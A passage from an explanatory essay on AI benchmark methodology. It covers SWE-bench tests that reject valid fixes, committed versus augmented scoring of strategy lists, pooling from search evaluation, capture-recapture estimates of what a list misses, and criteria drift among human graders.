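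One task concerns a date field in Django, a toolkit for building websites. The field has separate inputs for the year, month and day, and the program crashes if one of them is an enormous number. The fix must stop the crash, but the issue doesn't specify what the field should return. The original fix returns the text "0-0-0". Another developer could reasonably return the values the user submitted, because the field already does this for other invalid dates. That also stops the crash, but it fails the test, which accepts only "0-0-0".

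In the pipe example, this is like an expert who floated the ball out with water grading everyone else by whether the ball is wet. System A would fail because it used a vacuum hose. The two date fixes arguably even share a strategy, which is to catch the error and return something harmless. If so, the test is far too narrow as a rule for matching strategies.

### Finding tests that require too much

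The date field is an example from Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, a November study of how often this happens. They imagine competent developers who have read the task but have seen neither the tests nor the original fix. Would every correct fix that these developers might reasonably write pass the evaluation tests? The answer is a score from 1 to 4:

| Score | What the evaluation tests check | Does every reasonable fix pass? |
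|---|---|---|
| 1 | The behavior in the task description, almost word for word | Yes |
| 2 | Also what a careful reader would infer, such as a standard type of error | Yes |
| 3 | Visible behavior, but only one of several valid choices, such as an exact error message | No |
| 4 | How the author wrote the fix, such as a private function or a name that the task never mentions | No |

Two model judges, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, scored each task from its description and tests, without seeing the original fix. A task was flagged only if both judges gave it a 3 or 4.

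To check the judges, Aggarwal and Hu collected tasks that human audits had found to reject valid fixes. They also collected tasks that annotators had cleared and that at least 90% of the top 30 AI systems had solved, with different patches. They refined the prompt on some of these tasks, froze it, and ran it once on the other 206. The judges flagged 100 of the 112 faulty tasks (89%) and 4 of the 94 good ones (4%).

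These were clear cases, though, and the judges probably make more mistakes on ordinary tasks. Their agreement with each other fell from a kappa of 0.82 on the 206 tasks to 0.61 on all of SWE-bench Verified. The false-flag rate on Pro is unknown because the researchers had no Pro tasks they could assume were fine.

Across the full benchmarks, the judges flagged 117 of the 500 Verified tasks (23%) and 258 of the 731 Pro tasks (35%). The Verified figure is more surprising because experts reviewed those tasks in 2024 to remove this kind of problem.

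On average, the top 30 systems solved 31% of the flagged Verified tasks and 88% of the others. Flagged tasks tend to be harder, but that doesn't explain the whole gap. Among tasks that annotators expected to take less than 15 minutes, the systems solved 41% of the flagged tasks and 93% of the others. Still, the low success rate on flagged tasks doesn't show that the failed patches were correct.

### Loosening the tests

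Aggarwal and Hu therefore loosened the tests and regraded 2,186 failed patches from the top 30 systems. These patches had failed evaluation tests on flagged tasks but had passed the regression tests. Claude Opus 5.5 edited the evaluation tests to accept other reasonable fixes. It had the original fix and the judges' explanations, but none of the failed patches. An edited test counted only if the unfixed code still failed it, and the original fix and the patches that had passed before still passed it.

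With the looser tests, 1,331 of the 2,186 patches (61%) passed. One task came from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The issue was a request for pylint to follow a standard that keeps a program's data in a particular folder, but the original fix used a different folder, which the test then required. All 30 systems' patches had failed the original test, and all 30 passed the looser one.

But a looser test lets more patches through even if the original test was fair. To see how many, Aggarwal and Hu took 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged and told the model to loosen one requirement anyway. In a second comparison, they gave the model the same instructions for both groups and let it leave a test unchanged.

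| Failed patches that passed the edited tests | Flagged tasks | Unflagged tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Using the judges' findings (flagged) or forced to loosen (unflagged) | 61% | 29% |
| Same instructions, free to decline | 49% | 0% |

The gap between 61% and 29% is good evidence that the judges were detecting something real about the tests. If they had only been picking out hard tasks, loosening the tests should have helped about as much in both groups. The size of the gap is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 14 to 50 points, but it's unlikely to be zero.

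This result doesn't establish that 61% of the failed patches were correct. Subtracting 29 from 61 doesn't show that 32% were correct either, because the 29% comes from different tasks, and five of those 79 tasks supplied 96 of the 120 patches that passed. On the other 74 tasks, only 8% of patches passed. The researchers read some of the patches from the five tasks and found that, on four of the tasks, the patches fixed the reported case but missed a related one. The looser tests had accepted incomplete fixes, and they could have done the same on flagged tasks. For example, the edited pylint test would also accept a folder for temporary files, which nothing in the issue supports.

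The comparison between 49% and 0% is partly circular, which makes it less decisive than it looks. The model left all 79 unflagged tests unchanged, so no patch could newly pass them, and the same model had been one of the two judges.

What's missing is a verdict on the patches themselves, since Aggarwal and Hu read only a small sample. Blind adjudicators could read a random mix of newly passing patches from both groups without knowing which group each one came from. For now, the researchers treat the gain in scores as an upper bound. If every newly passing patch were correct, each of the 30 systems would gain between 33 and 60 tasks, and 28 of them would change rank. (Even the upper bound isn't certain, because some of the patches that still failed may also be correct.)

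*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined 150 recorded failures by AI agents that operate websites and desktop software. Two models reviewed the failures, and people checked 104 of them. In 16 cases (10.7%), the agent had succeeded but the automatic checker had rejected its work. The comparable figure for SWE-bench Verified is at most 1,331 of the 3,838 failures by the top 30 systems, or about 35%.

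### What OpenAI's engineers found

OpenAI has audited both benchmarks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) covers 138 Verified tasks that its o3 model didn't consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests were too narrow because they enforced details of one implementation. In one case, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a fix that doesn't use that name fails before the tests run. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide because they checked for functionality the task didn't specify. For example, one task describes a single issue, but its tests check all three issues that the original change fixed.

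*Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that the 59.4% isn't an estimate for the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that a model had trouble with. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, and the audit didn't examine 362 of the 500 tasks.

OpenAI also found that some models could pass unfair tests from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. On one, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the task didn't ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from a later version of Django. A system that has seen the reference can therefore pass where one that found its own solution fails.

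OpenAI recommended switching to Pro, then withdrew that advice in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an AI-assisted review found 27.4% of the Pro tasks broken, while human engineers found 34.1% broken. The engineers' figure is close to the 35% from the Spec-Test Coverage Gap study but doesn't confirm it, because "broken" also covers misleading instructions and tests that are too weak.

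OpenAI has a motive to blame the tests, since its own models are among those ranked. But researchers at Scale AI, which maintains SWE-Bench Pro, also found widespread problems. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks. In 141 of these, the main problem was tests that required something the instructions never stated.

### Errors in both directions

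Tests can also be too weak. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to write stricter tests for SWE-bench Verified. Of 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, the new ones rejected 2,184 (19.8%). In one example, 25 patches for a database tool worked only if the password was already text, which was the only case the original tests covered.

GPT-5 could see the original fix when it wrote the new tests, and some of the tests required details specific to that fix. Yu and colleagues had expected this and added a step to remove such details, but when they checked all 500 tasks by hand, 53 still had the problem. One task asked for a testing tool to stop crashing when it displayed a certain kind of data. The original fix cut the displayed text off at 42 characters, and a new test required every fix to stay within that limit. The researchers corrected the tests for these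 53 tasks before they counted the 2,184 rejections.

They describe the 53 out of 500 as a false-negative rate of 10.6%. That's misleading because, as Wu and colleagues note, the figure counts tasks with a bad test, not correct patches that a test rejected. A test tied to the original fix might reject no correct patches in practice, or nearly all of them.

An evaluator who only makes tests stricter will reject more correct work. Only loosening them will let more wrong work pass, and this is especially risky after the evaluator has read the failed patches. A clever patch that misses one requirement makes that requirement look optional, and the evaluator will tend to fix the tests that lowered the scores of whichever systems' patches they happened to read.

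Often the task description doesn't show whether a patch is correct either. Wu and colleagues discuss an earlier audit, PatchDiff, which looked for patches that behaved differently from the original fix. Its researchers examined 77 of these by hand and judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, but were uncertain about the other 51.

Changes to the tests are safest when the written requirements support them. *Longtail-SWE* (2026), a benchmark for less common programming languages, includes one change that loosened a task's tests and another that tightened them. In the first task, the tests required a particular way of storing some text, though the task left this open. Three rejected patches passed once the benchmark's developers removed that requirement. In the second, the tests covered only some of the error types that the task asked about, and broader tests rejected an incomplete patch that had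 previously passed.

Instead of loosening the tests, Dan and colleagues added any missing requirements to the instructions. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the original fix, then had to solve the task from the new text and pass the hidden tests. For the date field, this would mean telling every system to return "0-0-0". This is a good solution for software, but it would defeat the purpose of a strategy list, because an evaluator can't find out whether a system would think of the cloth sling on its own if the instructions have already told it to consider slings.

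These percentages don't estimate how often a strategy list would mark a correct strategy wrong. A test may reject a patch over one returned value, but a strategy list describes approaches more generally, so such differences shouldn't matter. An evaluator can also send off-list strategies to adjudicators, and the SWE-bench figures are a better guide to evaluations that skip this step.

### Does the harm grow as systems improve?

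Simple arithmetic suggests that rejecting correct fixes lowers the scores of better systems more. Suppose that 10 out of 100 tasks have unfair tests, which reject every correct fix a system is likely to write. A system that can solve 40% of both the fair and the unfair tasks scores 36, and unfair tests cause only 4 of its 64 failures. A system that can solve everything scores 90, and all 10 of its failures come from unfair tests rather than a lack of ability.

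There's good evidence for this effect. In CORE-Bench, agents rerun the code behind published research and report the results. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, found errors in 15 of the benchmark's 45 hardest tasks, including 7 where the grading could reject a valid alternative or a differently rounded number. Earlier agents often got stuck on incompatible software versions, so they rarely reached a correct answer for the grader to reject. Dan and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the tasks in the repaired version of SWE-bench Pro, which suggests that lack of ability caused few of the strongest systems' earlier failures on those tasks.

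The harm could also grow as systems improve and find solutions that evaluators didn't expect. A system that imitates familiar fixes will often make the same choices as the original developer, but a more inventive one has more ways to differ, and the benchmark's builders couldn't have checked their tests against its solutions. The same unfair tests would then reject a rising share of correct fixes.

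The data don't show this. Aggarwal and Hu list how many failed patches from each of the top 30 systems passed the looser tests, which allows a rough check. The 15 earliest submissions, from May to the start of September 2025, average 43 such patches, and the 15 latest average only slightly more, at 46. But the systems are too similar to reveal much of a trend, since they all date from a nine-month period and each solved between 353 and 396 tasks. Memorization could also hide a trend, because a newer model that has memorized the original fix will pass an unfair test that an equally capable model without that memory would fail.

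Better data would have to come from individual systems' failures. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, found no released counts of wrongly failed runs for each agent. These counts also matter for rankings, since neighbouring systems near the top of SWE-bench Verified typically differ by only 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points, or one or two tasks. Researchers could test whether unexpected solutions are making the problem worse by giving blind adjudicators a random sample of failed patches from several generations of models and comparing how many from each generation were correct. The tasks would have to be newer than all of the models' training data, so that no model could have memorised the original fix.

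## Recording later additions and reporting two scores

When adjudicators accept a strategy that isn't on the committed list, the evaluator can record it in a separate log. If it were added to the list, the list would no longer match its published hash, and readers couldn't see which strategies the experts thought of on their own. The evaluator can then report one score on the committed set and another that also counts the accepted additions.

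### What goes into the log

Here is an entry for System B's cloth sling, assuming that somebody tried it and that the adjudicators had already accepted the compressed air:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Strategy | Work a cloth sling under the ball and pull it up |
| Date | May 14, four days after the systems ran |
| Proposed by | System B |
| Outputs the proposer had read | None |
| Ruling | Accepted as valid and distinct by both adjudicators |
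| Reason | It got the ball out in three tries out of five. It supports the ball from below, so it would work on a ball too slippery for the tongs |
| Effect on scores | A falls from 3/6 to 3/7, B rises from 3/6 to 4/7 |

What the proposer had read matters most when the proposer is a person. Suppose expert one writes a week later to say that dry sand would also work. Dry sand may be a good strategy, but if the expert had just read B's answer, the suggestion isn't evidence of what experts come up with unprompted.

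A plan's filing date doesn't show which results its author had already seen. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (Li, 2026) tested two versions of a model that reads reports of clinical trials. Li registered the plan for the first version at 00:36 UTC on October 1, 2026, and filed an amendment for the second at 15:31 the same day, before the second version had made any test predictions. But Li had already seen the first version's results on the same test questions and used them in three decisions about the second version. The amendment disclosed all three. A reader who saw only the filing times would think the second plan was as blind as the first.

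Adjudicators need to be able to mark a proposed addition as unresolved, as well as accepted or rejected. In *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, Xiao and Cai (2026) audited nine benchmarks in which AI systems apply written rules to individual cases. In one benchmark, they found an answer that its source document didn't support, but they couldn't establish the right one, so they left it unresolved. They also reported a proposed correction that turned out to be a false alarm. Logging rejected proposals helps keep rulings consistent. If the adjudicators reject motor oil as an addition because it counts as floating the ball, the written ruling makes it harder for them to decide the opposite when another system suggests oil a month later.

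The reason for a later addition should refer to the task and the matching rule, not to how many systems had the idea. In *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026), a test of whether AI models know Australian clinical rules, the models' consensus was wrong on one question and right on another. On a billing question, eight of nine models agreed on an answer that the official source contradicts. On a question about rheumatic fever, 19 of 28 models contradicted the answer key, and the key was wrong.

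To keep the adjudicators blind, somebody else should fill in the effect on scores after the ruling. Li has a similar column in a table of seven departures from the registered plans, so a reader can find the important ones in a minute. Some are trivial, such as a configuration file that Li added so that a website would count downloads. In a more serious one, Li never trained one candidate model because of a software error and couldn't make a planned comparison.

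### New versions instead of overwritten ones

Sometimes the committed list is wrong. For example, if the skewer skids off the ball, strategy 5 should not have been included. The evaluator should then issue a second version with its own date and hash, and leave the first in place.

Several recent benchmarks correct errors by issuing a new release. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), which tests whether software can detect malicious add-ons for AI agents, does this whenever a label is corrected. The version used in the paper never changes, and published results stay attached to the old release. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which tests agents that operate computers, recommends comparing results only within the same release.

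*WorkBench Revisited* (2026) corrected a two-year-old benchmark of office tasks and rescored GPT-4 on both versions. GPT-4 scored 49% on the original and 57% on the corrected version. If the paper had overwritten the old benchmark, someone comparing a new model's score with GPT-4's published 49% could have mistaken the eight-point gain from the corrections for progress in AI.

A correction requires running the systems again if it changes what they see, but not if it only affects grading, a distinction Xiao and Cai make. In a set of 300 tax problems, the program that computed the reference answers had skipped an instruction to enter zero instead of a negative number. Fixing it changed 27 answers, and the researchers could regrade the old responses. In another benchmark, the question left out the tax rates needed to answer it. Adding them creates a new question, and nobody knows how the models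 would have answered it. In the pipe example, accepting the sling only requires regrading, but telling the systems that the pipe leaks requires new runs.

The rheumatic fever question needed both regrading and a rerun. Epstein had written the answer key from a 2017 review, and the guideline had changed in 2020. Correcting the key and regrading the stored answers changed models' scores by 0.7 points, some up and some down. But every model had also answered a version of the question that quoted the relevant rule in its outdated form. Those answers were unusable, so Epstein marked them as unmeasured until someone runs the models again. Evaluators can regrade only if they have saved the models' full answers, not just the scores.

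Freezing each version doesn't stop outputs from influencing the next one. In *ARBOR*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a reference of nearly 47,000 labelled reasoning steps to check a model that labels such steps automatically. When judges disagreed about a label, a person decided. The researchers wrote the decision into a rulebook, used a script to apply it to every step, and froze the reference again with a new hash after each round. They never edited a label just to match the model being tested. These are good habits, but in a final audit the researchers reviewed the steps that the model had labelled differently from the reference in all five of its attempts. They found the reference right on 90% of these steps, and the audit and its rulings raised the model's measured accuracy on one task by 1 percentage point.

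The corrections may all have been right. But an audit that looks only at disagreements can't find steps where the model and the reference made the same mistake, so it tends to make the model look better. An evaluator who rechecks only the listed strategies that a favourite system missed has the same problem. It's better to recheck a random sample, or everything.

### The two scores

Let C be the committed set, E the accepted additions (the extras), and S the set of strategies that a system produced. Vertical bars mean "the number of strategies in". Then

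committed score = |S ∩ C| / |C|

augmented score = |S ∩ (C ∪ E)| / |C ∪ E|

where ∩ means "in both sets" and ∪ means "in either set". If the adjudicators accept both compressed air and the sling, E contains strategies 6 and 7, and the pipe example comes out like this:

| | Committed score | Augmented score |
|---|---|---|
| System A | 3/5 (60%) | 3/7 (43%) |
| System B | 2/5 (40%) | 4/7 (57%) |

System A leads on the first score and System B on the second. A system's result rises from the first score to the second if it found a larger share of the additions than of the committed set. B's result rises because it found both additions but only 2 of the 5 committed strategies. A found neither addition, so its result drops 17 points even though its outputs are the same.

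The committed score measures how many of the strategies the experts listed in advance the system also found. No system's output can change that list, so an evaluator can compare a system from this year with one from next year, provided the task, matching rule and number of runs stay the same. But the score gives no credit for originality. If a third system found ten excellent strategies that neither expert had listed, and nothing else, its committed score would be zero.

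The augmented score measures the share of all strategies known to work so far that the system found. It gives B credit for the sling, but it depends on which other systems took part and on the adjudicators' rulings. It also goes out of date as new systems are tested. In *AusClinBench*, Epstein at first excluded any question that no model had answered correctly, reasoning that it was probably unclear. When 15 newer models were added in September 2026, some of them answered a few of these questions correctly, and those questions then counted against all the July models. The July scores moved by up to about 1.4 points, though that includes the effect of repairing two other questions.

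The difference between the two scores can be informative. *CulturalCrosswords* graded each answer once against the reference and once against a list that also included known alternatives. Giving models the length of each answer raised the first score by 22.8 percentage points but the second by only 8.4. Much of the apparent improvement therefore seems to have come from choosing the expected wording. GPT-5.5, for example, changed COCACOLA to COKE. With only the first score, a reader would probably have greatly overestimated how much the lengths helped the models understand the clues. In the pipe example, a big rise from the committed to the augmented score means that the system's ideas differ from the experts' but still work.

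The augmented score is also fairer for comparing AI systems with the experts, because the committed set consists of the experts' own ideas. On the committed set, expert one gets 4/5 and expert two gets 3/5, so neither AI system scores higher than either expert. On the augmented set, expert one gets 4/7, the same as B, and expert two gets 3/7, the same as A.

*FactReview* (2026) made this kind of comparison for an AI system that checks research papers. For each paper, three people listed the checkable claims before they saw the system's output. Adjudicators then combined the human and AI lists and removed invalid claims, without knowing which list each claim came from. The people found 68.3% of the combined list on average, and the system found 88.1%. Scoring the system only against the human lists would have given it no credit for valid claims the people missed.

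### Lessons from search engines

Researchers who test search engines have worked with lists built from systems' outputs for decades. A collection may hold millions of documents, too many for people to judge for every query, so the researchers take the top results from every participating search engine and have people judge only those. This is called *pooling*. Documents outside the pool count as irrelevant, a practice that *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (Gienapp, Potthast and colleagues, 2025) describes as the de facto standard.

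Pooling is reasonably fair to the search engines that took part, because people judged all their top results. A search engine tested later may find relevant documents that nobody has judged. Those documents count as mistakes, so engines with more original results are penalized more.

Abbasiantaeb, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Reusability of Conversational Search Test Collections*, call these unjudged documents "holes". To estimate how many holes a new team's systems would have, they took existing pools and removed the documents that only one team's systems had found. They removed whole teams rather than single systems because systems from the same team tend to be similar, so the remaining ones would have found many of the same documents. The average number of holes was about 18.6 in one collection and 7.6 in another, which had drawn on more systems. The equivalent for AI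 models would be to remove everything from one developer.

In *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection* (September 2026), Nelson, Bhathena and colleagues measured how such holes affect rankings. They tested 11 search systems from six families on four collections, with GPT-4.1 judging relevance. For each family, they counted as irrelevant any documents that only that family had found, then checked which pairs of systems changed places and how much any system's score fell. The score runs from 0 to 1 and rewards putting relevant documents near the top of the first ten results.

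| Collection | Pairs that changed places | Largest drop in score |
|---|---|---|
| TREC-COVID (research on COVID-19) | 10 | 0.055 |
| FiQA (questions about finance) | 8 | 0.033 |
| FinRAGBench-V (financial documents) | 1 | 0.012 |
| NQ (general questions) | 0 | 0.008 |

The families found more of the same documents in the NQ collection, so leaving one out did little harm there.

Judging each new system's documents removed all 19 ranking errors. This was guaranteed, because an error here meant a departure from the complete pool's ranking, and judging the missing documents restores that pool. The result shows that unjudged documents caused the errors and that the repair is affordable, but not that GPT-4.1's judgments were right. Nelson and colleagues later used the same method on 62 search configurations, collecting about 766,000 judgments for roughly $800.

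Only the additions are a pool, because no tested system contributed to the experts' committed set. The augmented score therefore has the same bias. The sizes in the table don't apply to strategy lists, though. A search pool can hold hundreds of documents per query, while a strategy list may hold five entries, so one unjudged strategy affects the score much more. Leaving B's two ideas unjudged would lower its score from 57% to 40%.

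### Judge every system's ideas, then rescore them all

Suppose the evaluator tests System C a month later, and it suggests water, adhesive, and dry sand. Nobody has ruled on dry sand. If the evaluator leaves it unjudged, C scores 2/7, or 29%. That is a lower limit on C's true score, whereas the scores for A and B are exact because adjudicators have ruled on everything they produced. Comparing C with A and B would therefore be unfair.

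If the adjudicators accept the sand, the list grows to eight strategies and C scores 3/8 (38%). If the evaluator then leaves A's old score of 3/7 (43%) on the leaderboard, A appears to be ahead of C, even though each found three of the eight strategies. The evaluator therefore also has to change A's score to 3/8 and B's to 4/8.

Augmented scores are comparable across systems only if adjudicators rule on every system's off-list strategies, the evaluator recomputes every score whenever the list grows, and all systems get the same number of runs.

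Researchers studying AI judges have run into something close to the first half of this problem. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) built a reference list of errors in medical text, partly by adjudicating disagreements between human annotators and an AI judge. The researchers then scored 18 new runs that hadn't contributed to the list, half of which used the same model and prompt as the original judge. The new runs scored lower on both precision (how many of the errors they flagged were on the list) and recall (how many of the listed errors they flagged). The researchers note that some of the flags counted as mistakes might have been accepted as real errors in the text if anyone had adjudicated them.

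Sometimes there are too many candidates to judge them all. For *CMASS* (2026), a test of AI search agents, three systems' search logs contained 41,312 question–document pairs that nobody had judged. Judges reviewed only the 4,403 that matched certain text patterns, without being told which system had found each document. *CMASS* then credited each accepted document to every system that had found it.

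That filter was the same for all three systems, but it would be risky for strategies. It required patterns to match documents the researchers had already accepted. A similar filter for strategies would keep ideas that resemble the listed ones and discard the most original. If adjudicators can't judge every off-list strategy, it would be safer to take a random sample of tasks and judge everything each system produced on them.

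Even when the evaluator follows the rule, a third system can reverse the order of two others. On a single task this can't happen, because A and B always have the same denominator, and an addition that neither of them found doesn't change how many strategies each one has. But it can happen when the evaluator averages over tasks:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, before | 3/4 | 1/5 | 47.5% |
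| B, before | 1/4 | 3/5 | 42.5% |
| A, after C adds two strategies to task 1 | 3/6 | 1/5 | 35% |
| B, after C adds two strategies to task 1 | 1/6 | 3/5 | 38.3% |

A's advantage on task 1 shrinks because the list got longer, and B moves ahead. Nelson and colleagues looked for this effect by adding their 11 search systems in 500 random orders per collection. Only pairs of systems with final scores within 0.001 of each other changed places. Strategy lists are much shorter, so bigger reversals are likely. An evaluator should therefore date every augmented score and say which systems had contributed by then.

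### Estimating what the list still lacks

An evaluator can get a rough idea of how many strategies are missing before any AI system runs, as long as at least two experts wrote their lists independently. In the pipe example, expert one listed four strategies and expert two listed three, of which two were the same. Expert two therefore found two of expert one's four, or half. If expert two finds about half of *all* the strategies, and found three, there should be about six in total. In general,

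estimated total = (length of list one × length of list two) / number in both

which gives 4 × 3 / 2 = 6. That's one more than the five on the combined list. The two AI systems then brought the total to seven, so the estimate was already too low.

Ecologists use this method to count animals. They catch some, mark them, let them go, and see how many of the next catch have marks. Epidemiologists use it to estimate how many cases of a disease two registers have both missed. *Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands* gives a version for small samples, which adds one to each count and subtracts one at the end:

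(4 + 1) × (3 + 1) / (2 + 1) − 1 ≈ 5.7

The usual 95% interval for this estimate runs from 3.6 to 7.7. The lower end is impossible because the experts had already found five, so two short lists can't give a precise estimate.

The method also depends on several assumptions listed in the hepatitis study, including that you can reliably tell when the same case appears in both registers. For strategies, we use the matching rule to decide this, and a single decision can change the estimate substantially. If expert one had written "water" and expert two "oil", and the rule treated them as different strategies, the overlap would drop to one and the estimate would double to 12.

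Another assumption is that every case is equally likely to appear in a given register. Strategies badly violate this assumption, because some are much more obvious than others. Suppose there are 12 ways to get the ball out. Two are so obvious that every expert lists them, and each expert has a one-in-five chance of thinking of each of the other ten. On average, an expert lists 2 + 10 × 1/5 = 4 strategies, and two experts share both obvious ones and 10 × 1/5 × 1/5 = 0.4 of the others, or 2.4 in total. With these averages, the formula gives 4 × 4 / 2.4 ≈ 6.7, little more than half the true number.

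The error arises because the obvious strategies make the two lists similar, and under the formula, similar lists imply that the experts have found nearly everything. Without the two obvious strategies, the formula gives 2 × 2 / 0.4 = 10, which is correct. But an evaluator doesn't know in advance which strategies are obvious to everyone.

The estimate also tends to be too low if the experts learned from the same textbook or talked to each other beforehand. *On the estimation of population size* (2017) notes that this kind of dependence between lists is common in public health and leads to underestimates. The estimate would be too high if one expert agreed to think about liquids and the other about tools, because their lists would overlap very little.

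More experts would help. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, a review of studies that used this method, recommends at least three sources, because assessing whether two sources depend on each other requires a third. Software engineers have used the same idea to estimate how many defects a team of inspectors has missed, and *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) puts the minimum at four inspectors. The evaluator has to keep each expert's original list, since a merged list doesn't show who found what.

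The AI systems can serve as another source once they have run. Together, A and B found five strategies, three of which were among the experts' five. That gives an estimated total of 5 × 5 / 3 ≈ 8.3 strategies, about one more than the seven now known.

The same calculation works for the competition mathematics in *Beyond Accuracy*, where the four models found 50 strategies beyond the 217 listed. The best model found 69% of the list, so the four together found between 69% and 100% of it. The formula then gives a total of between 267 and about 290 strategies. Since 267 are already known, at most about 23 would still be missing. This estimate is probably too low, because the list and the models may miss the same strategies, and some strategies are much more obvious than others.

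*Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) considers a similar problem with AI agents that search for relevant documents, and estimates the share they have found as a range instead of a single number. Its limits apply even with unlimited data. Similarly, more tasks wouldn't fix the estimate for strategies if the same two experts kept overlooking the same kind of idea. An evaluator should therefore publish the estimate as a rough minimum, and look for another expert if the estimate is much higher than the number of strategies on the list.

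## The case for freezing the list and the case against it

Every frozen list leaves something out, and the overlap between experts gives only a rough idea of how much. An evaluator might reasonably prefer to keep the list open and improve it while reading the systems' answers. The argument for committing it first has four premises:

1. People who have seen the outputs judge differently from people who haven't.
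2. This difference can change verdicts about what a system missed.
3. Committing the list first removes the discretion responsible.
4. The evaluator can measure and report how incomplete the committed list is.

### Do the premises hold?

Seeing outputs changes how people judge. The experiments on hindsight support this, as do two studies in which people changed their grading criteria after reading AI systems' answers. Opponents of freezing the list agree, but they think many of the changes were improvements.

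Whether different judgments lead to different verdicts depends on the kind of verdict. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) used 2,430 versions of the same experiment to test language models for anchoring, the tendency to drift towards a number mentioned earlier. Depending on the version, the models showed strong anchoring, none, or the reverse. But in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), a ranking of search systems hardly depended on such choices. The standard version of the test clearly separated 76 pairs of systems, and none of the 59 other versions with a sensible rubric reversed the order of any pair. All the reversals came from rubrics the researchers had designed to fail, such as one made up of easy criteria.

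Rankings can also stay mostly the same when judges disagree about many individual items. When Nelson and colleagues had a second model rejudge one of their document collections, the two judges disagreed about 27% of the documents but put 89% of the pairs of search systems in the same order. So an evaluator who only wants to know which of two very different systems finds more strategies, averaged over hundreds of tasks, may not need to worry much about who had seen the outputs before the list was frozen. Verdicts about single items, such as "System A missed the sling," are much easier to change.

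Committing the list prevents evaluators from choosing alternatives after seeing who found them, but it leaves other kinds of discretion. A judge still has to apply the matching rule, and may not follow it. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a test on 1,000 medical conversations in which researchers reversed the meaning of a grading criterion and asked a model judge to grade the same answer again. The verdict should have flipped every time, but it flipped in only 16.8% of cases with Gemma and 32.2% with LLaMA. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, so some of them may have been faulty. If a judge gives the same ruling under "oil counts as floating" and "oil doesn't count as floating", writing the rule down in advance doesn't constrain its rulings. An evaluator can check for this by trying both versions on the judge before committing either.

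Model judges can also favour models from their own family when the rubric is fixed. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), Gemma judges tended to overrate other Gemma models, and one overrated its own answers by nearly 11 points. Llama judges showed no strong preference of this kind. The bias was lower for criteria that are easier to verify, such as whether an answer followed instructions.

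Written plans tend to have gaps too. A review of 300 psychology papers, cited by Maziarz in *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*, found that preregistrations often lacked methodological details and that authors frequently departed from them without saying so. Observers of a preregistered medical trial in the Netherlands saw researchers make some decisions without considering alternatives. The researchers couldn't have registered those decisions, because they didn't know they were making them. More detailed plans seem to work better, at least in economics experiments.

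An evaluator can measure only part of a frozen list's incompleteness. Abbasiantaeb and colleagues distinguish between results that nobody has judged and unjudged results that are actually relevant. Anyone can count the first kind, but counting the second requires judging each one. Neither count includes strategies that nobody has noticed. An open list misses those too, and without a record of who added what and when, it's harder to estimate how many it misses.

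The remaining argument is weaker than the one in the four premises. Committing to the list in advance removes one important kind of discretion, reduces some others if the plan is detailed, and makes the gaps easier to study. It may still do more harm than good if people need to see outputs to know what belongs on the list.

### Criteria drift

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known evidence that people's criteria change as they grade outputs. The paper coined the term *criteria drift* for this problem. People need criteria to grade outputs, but grading outputs helps them work out their criteria.

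Nine people recruited from industry, all with experience building software on language models, each used a tool called EvalGen for up to 40 minutes. The tool suggests grading criteria, turns them into automatic checks, and has the user mark some outputs as good or bad. The outputs came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had to pick out up to three well-known entities (such as people or companies) from each of 100 tweets and describe each in a sentence.

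Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new types of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them, for example, began by failing any answer that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing that the answers varied on this, they wanted to require only that *most* of the entities be proper nouns. Another participant wasn't sure whether a company's name should count if it had appeared in the tweet only as a hashtag, and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

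Shankar and colleagues conclude that it's impossible to settle criteria completely before people judge outputs. They doubt that more time would have fixed this, because the participants were adapting their criteria to the particular outputs they saw. They compare the participants to teachers who revise a marking scheme as they discover what students get wrong.

The study had nine participants and one main task, which is enough to show that criteria drift happens but not how common it is. It also didn't test whether the later criteria were better. Adding a criterion after noticing a new kind of error looks like learning, but relaxing "all" to "most" after seeing that the model often breaks the rule looks more like lowering the standard to suit the model, which a frozen list is meant to prevent.

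Strategy lists should also drift less than these criteria did, because whether a sling can lift the ball doesn't depend on anybody's preferences. Criteria drift is a bigger threat to the matching rule, because whether a jet of air and a vacuum hose count as the same strategy depends on what the evaluator cares about, and they may not have thought about that until they see an answer that uses a jet of air.

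### Criteria written before and after

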